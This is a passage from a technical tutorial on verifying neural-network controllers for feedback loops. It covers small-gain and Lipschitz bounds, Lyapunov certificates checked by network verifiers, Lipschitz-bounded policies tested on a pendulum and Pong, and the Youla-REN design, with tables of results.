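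| Plant | Layers | Full inequality | New method | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state variable | 20 | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One state variable | 60 | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| One state variable | 100 | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One state variable | 5,000 | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five state variables | 20 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five state variables | 60 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
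| Five state variables | 100 | out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| Five state variables | 5,000 | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

The full inequality ran out of memory at 80 layers on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The new method came within 3 per cent of it wherever both could run. Depth still limits the choice of Lipschitz algorithm for the first stage. At 5,000 layers, the most accurate one also ran out of memory and the next most accurate took more than an hour, so the bounds reported for that depth come from a faster, less accurate algorithm.

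A spacecraft docking example is closer to a real application. A conventional controller steers the craft, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction, and each thruster's strength may be wrong by 5 per cent. The bound on the gain from a thrust disturbance to the state was 1.15 with the full inequality, 1.23 with the new method and 1.79 with small gain. The example uses the physical model from the docking problem that no tool solved in the 2026 reachability competition, but it has a different controller and the analysis doesn't include that problem's speed limit.

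The plant in all these examples is linear, apart from the bounded uncertainty. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the state settles. Wang, Seiler and colleagues construct a time-varying loop without disturbances in which any two runs approach each other but neither comes to rest.

### Lyapunov functions and where they hold

For many loops, no certificate can cover every state. Suppose the plant is x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t and the motor limits the action to between −1 and 1. From x = 11, even the strongest correction leads to 11.1, and any state above 10 likewise keeps growing. Any guarantee for this loop must therefore specify the region where it holds.

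A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it must fall at every step:

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x)

The x² in the quadratic-constraint example is a Lyapunov function. The weighted length √(p² + 100q²) for the matrix [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] from the discussion of contraction is also one, because each step reduces it to at most 0.61 times its previous value. If each step also adds an error whose weighted length is at most e, the state's weighted length stays within e/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6e, once the effect of the starting state has faded.

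A proof that V falls throughout a box doesn't show that the state stays in the box. In this example, the proof might cover only the square where p and q both lie between −1 and 1. The corner (1, 1) moves to (2.5, 0.5), which is outside the square, even though V falls. From there, the proof doesn't show whether V falls again on the next step.

The guarantee therefore applies to a sublevel set, the set of states where V is below some limit c. The largest one that fits in the square is an ellipse that reaches 1 along p but only 0.1 along q, and it covers 8 per cent of the square. States in the rest of the square may also be safe, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

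### Proving that the function falls

When the policy is a network, and often V is too, nobody can check the condition by hand. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a verifier that treats V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) as a single function and uses CROWN to compute a linear lower bound for it over a box of states. If the bound is positive everywhere in the box, V falls in one step from every state in it. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, while older general-purpose solvers make little use of graphics processors and scale poorly.

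The verifier accepts only boxes, but a sublevel set usually has curved edges. Proving that V falls throughout a surrounding box often fails, because V may rise in the corners outside the sublevel set. The tutorial therefore requires only that, for every state in the box, either V is above the sublevel set's limit or V falls. A separate check must rule out jumps from the sublevel set to states outside the box.

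Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the policy and V together. They first train the policy to imitate a conventional linear controller, then train V to decrease along that policy's trajectories. Next, they train both on states where a search has found V increasing. Finally, they use a solver to check the condition on every cell of a grid and add any violations to the training data.

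Their proof of invariance uses a second, larger box that contains every state the loop can reach in one step from the verified box. Let c* be the smallest value of V in the region between the two boxes. A state that starts in the verified box with V below c* can't enter this region on the next step, because V decreases on that step and is at least c* throughout the region. The same argument applies to every later step, so the state stays in the verified box forever.

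They tested several kinds of V on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables and five training runs per method. One kind, the PLNet, is a network built so that V stays between two multiples of the squared distance from the target. On the pendulum, the average certified area within a training square of area 576 was 132 with a PLNet and 60 with an ordinary quadratic function. Verifying further rings around the square, without retraining, raised these areas to 821 and 324. On the vehicle, the PLNet certified slightly more within the training square (13.6 against 12.1), but the quadratic function certified more after the extension (55.8 against 24.2), so a more flexible function doesn't always certify a larger area.

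The pendulum is also easy to stabilize. Its motor can apply about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts, so most sensible policies would succeed.

On the pendulum, a tighter limit on how far the sublevel sets could stretch gave a larger certified area. The area after extension was 1,511 when the ratio between the PLNet's upper and lower Lipschitz-type bounds was 2, and 232 when the ratio was 32. Each figure comes from a single training run, and on the vehicle the trend was irregular. A tight limit can also exclude every valid Lyapunov function. In the ellipse example, a single step could lengthen a deviation by a factor of 1.21 if q were weighted only twice as heavily as p, instead of ten times.

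The proof leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, where V is too close to zero for the solver to reliably confirm that V is decreasing. With further conditions, we can show that the loop ends up near the target, but not that it converges to it exactly.

A certified region can be much smaller than the region in which the controller works. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a solver verified a network that holds an iron ball at a set height with a magnet. A numerical check found that the Lyapunov function V also decreases well outside the guaranteed region, which suggests that the controller can recover from larger deviations than the proof covers.

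Lyapunov conditions have also become a standard test for network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a problem in which V must decrease for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small trained network so that tools that handle only ReLU networks could attempt the problem. A proof therefore applies to the approximate dynamics, and the difference from the true equations needs a separate bound.

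### Policies with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Instead of analysing a trained network, a designer can choose an architecture that satisfies a bound for any parameter values. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) tested this approach in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* on two tasks, swinging a pendulum upright and playing the video game Pong.

On the pendulum, a policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored −157, close to the −153 of an unrestricted policy. When measurements were delayed by 0.1 seconds, only the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright. Lowering the bound to 3 harmed performance even without a disturbance.

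On Pong, the type of layer mattered as much as the bound. The score in the table runs from −21 to 21, and the last column gives the average size of the smallest image perturbation that made the policy lose:

| Policy | Lipschitz bound | Score, undisturbed | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | never won |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
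| Sandwich layers | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

Spectral normalisation limits each layer separately, but the layers rarely all reach their limits for the same input, so the network is much less sensitive than the bound allows. With a bound of 20, the largest sensitivity a search found was about 6, and the policy lost nearly every point. Sandwich layers take the activation functions into account and can represent more policies under the same bound.

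The attacks in Pong were chosen one step at a time, so an attack planned over many steps might succeed with smaller perturbations. The architecture guarantees a bound only on the policy's sensitivity, and the effect on the closed loop depends on the plant.

### Why a smaller Lipschitz constant is not always safer

The small-gain theorem requires a plant with a finite gain, which excludes any plant that is unstable without feedback. Such a plant needs a policy that reacts strongly enough to stabilise it, even though the theorem's condition seems easiest to meet with a policy that reacts as little as possible. On the plant x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t, a policy with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 or less can reduce the growth factor only to 1.0, so deviations never fade. The zero network from the earlier example has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant and so ranks as safest by that measure, but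 its loop diverges.

The best constant is not just above 0.1 either. Suppose the policy is u = −k(x + e), where e is a measurement error of bounded size. The largest lasting deviation is then k/(1 − |1.1 − k|) times the largest error:

| Feedback gain k | Growth factor | Deviation per unit of measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | no limit |
| 0.11 | 0.99 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
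| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | −0.9 | 20 |

Raising the feedback gain k from 0.11 to 1.1 makes the policy ten times as sensitive to measurement errors but the closed loop only a tenth as sensitive. Above 1.1, the policy over-corrects and the loop becomes more sensitive again. An engineer who caps the policy's Lipschitz constant therefore needs to know how much feedback the plant requires, and can't determine that from the network alone.

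### The Youla-REN

Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, design the loop to be stable instead of limiting the policy. They start with a conventional controller that already stabilises the plant. An observer, a model running alongside the plant, predicts each measurement from earlier measurements and actions. The trained network receives the "surprise", the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, and adds a correction to the conventional controller's action.

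On the plant x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t + w_t, the surprise x_{t+1} − 0.5x_t − u_t is exactly w_t. The network's action always cancels out of its own future input, so the network adds no new feedback loop. Even a network with a gain of 100 keeps the state within 2 × (1 + 100) = 202 times the largest disturbance, which is stable but very poor control. For a network that reads the state directly, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for gains below 0.5.

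This design is named after Youla, who used it in the 1970s to describe all linear stabilising controllers of a linear plant. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is a network with memory that is contracting and has a finite Lipschitz constant by construction. For linear plants, combining the Youla design with a REN can produce every contracting loop with a finite Lipschitz constant, and no others, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any controller that gives such a loop.

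The cancellation can fail if the plant is nonlinear and the observer's prediction is imperfect. Barbara, Wang and colleagues give an example with the plant x_{t+1} = 0.5|x_t| + u_t + w_t, an observer that doesn't use the measurements, and a constant disturbance of 2. Because of the absolute value, the prediction error depends on the action, which creates a new feedback loop. Two runs from different starting states never converge, but the state stays within bounds proportional to the size of the disturbance.

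To restore convergence in such cases, they limit the network's Lipschitz constant so that its product with the gain of the rest of the loop is below 1. This is the small-gain condition again, but the surprise architecture makes it much less restrictive. On a linearised cart-pole with an uncertain pole mass, the network's Lipschitz constant could be up to 1.7, compared with 0.15 for a network that reads the measurements directly. The filters on the two networks' inputs also scale the signals differently, and with that scaling included, the surprise-based correction could be about 230 times as strong relative to its input.

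This freedom greatly affected the results. The network that read the measurements directly performed far worse under its tighter limit. Removing the frequency filter also worsened performance, because the same limit then applied to slow and fast signals. Replacing the REN with a linear system worsened performance too.

Without a built-in guarantee, instability could go unnoticed during training. In another test, policies were trained on 100-second runs of a plant with two state variables. Some of the policies that read the measurements directly beat the base controller over 100 seconds but became unstable in longer runs. On the cart-pole, an unrestricted recurrent network did well for most pole masses but diverged for light poles after the training horizon. The Youla-REN remained stable over the whole range of masses.

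To use it, however, the engineer needs a controller that already stabilises the plant and an observer that matches the plant exactly when there are no disturbances. A REN also has to solve an equation at every step, which can be slow for large networks. Policies trained without the controller or observer often failed to stabilise the cart-pole. The successful ones needed many more rounds of training to reach a similar cost, and the best of them still became unstable when it ran for longer than it had in training.
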